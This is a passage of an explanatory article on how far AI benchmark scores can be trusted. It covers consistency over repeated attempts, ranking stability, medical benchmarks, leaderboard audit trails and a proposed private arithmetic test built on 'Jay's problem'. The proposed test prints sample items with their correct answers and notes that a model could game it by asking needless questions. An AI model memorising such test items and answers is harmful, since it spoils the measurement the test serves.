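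Five attempts per task are too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent with a 50% chance of passing every task should score 0 for consistency, but with five attempts it would average 0.2, because some tasks look predictable by chance. An agent that fails every attempt gets a perfect 1, so the consistency score means little without the average score.

Rabanser and colleagues' overall measure combines consistency, robustness to the changes described earlier, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Another possible reason is that small models fail the hard tasks every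 time, which counts as consistent.

Having an agent attempt a task five times costs about five times as much as a single attempt, and it measures only how much the results vary on that task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that agent rankings also depend on which tasks the tester chose, how hard they were, who or what judged the results, and the software that ran the agents. Repeating a task doesn't correct for any of these factors.

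### What should a benchmark score be used for?

Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how good they are. In his account on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems website, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. But accuracy doesn't carry over even between similar datasets.

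The two versions of FrontierCode mostly fit this pattern. Scores fell by very different amounts, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stayed first and second. SWE-2 changed rank the most, dropping from third to sixth of eight models. This is a fairly easy test of Hardt's claim, since the same company designed both versions. Rankings of language models are also less dependable than those from ImageNot, because some models have trained more than others on tasks like those in the test.

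For medicine, even a dependable ranking isn't enough. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify using them on patients. Many health AI systems did well on past data and then failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores brought clear clinical benefits. The paper calls for more prospective studies, which follow what happens after a system comes into use. The British trial of medical chatbots supports the paper's argument, since the models' exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did when using them. But if systems with modest scores can be valuable, developers also need to be careful about rejecting models because of a benchmark.

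In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every published ranking to come with an audit trail. The trail would report the results of manual checks, any requirements that appear only in the hidden tests, attempts to prevent leaks into training data, and a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on an internal coding test without disclosing its contents.

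An audit trail would make disputes about a test easier to settle, though it wouldn't make the test more realistic. OpenAI published its estimate that 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't remove those tasks and recalculate the scores. Publishing the verdicts would take little work compared with having five engineers review 286 tasks.

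### A corrected version of the snowball test

To measure how well a model handles everyday arithmetic when the facts are scattered, incomplete or part of a larger plan, a tester could write 300 new problems like Jay's, keep them private and prepare five versions of each.

| Version | Jay's problem | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The usual text | 5 hours |
| Long | The same facts spread over thirty pages of family messages | 5 hours |
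| Incomplete | The target of 60 is missing, but a simulated Jay supplies it if asked | 5 hours by the end of the conversation |
| Chained | The model works out how long Jay needs, then when to start for a 2 p.m. fight | 9 a.m. |
| Control for the chain | The model gets the 5 hours and works out only when to start | 9 a.m. |

The incomplete version leaves out the target but keeps the melting, so that the model can't give a valid answer without asking. The tester should also count unnecessary questions the model asks when given the original version, or a model could do well by asking about everything.

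Before the test, two people who haven't seen the answer key should solve every version of each problem. Someone should give them the missing target when they ask for it. If their answers differ from each other or from the key, the tester should fix or remove the problem and publish the reason.

Each model then attempts every version five times, which makes 7,500 conversations (300 × 5 × 5). For each problem i, let dᵢ be the average mark on the altered version minus the average mark on the original. For the chained version, the control replaces the original. Then

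average difference D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₃₀₀) / 300

standard error = s / √300

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If s is 0.4, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the test could usually detect a drop of 7 points but would often miss one of 3. Halving the error would take 1,200 problems.

To check the simulated Jay, the tester could choose 60 of the incomplete problems and have three people take over each conversation after the opening message. The resulting score would have a standard error of up to about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 14 points, like the largest in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but not a gap of 5 points.

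In an invented example, a tester might report that a model scored 94% on the original problems, 6 points lower on long ones and 15 points lower on incomplete ones. The model might also score 4 points lower on chained problems than on their control, and solve 85% of the original problems in all five attempts. The tester would also publish the standard errors, the results with real people, the cost and the list of removed problems.

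Writing and checking the 900 long, incomplete or chained versions would take 450 hours at half an hour each. Cognition's developers spent about 450 hours on eleven tasks.
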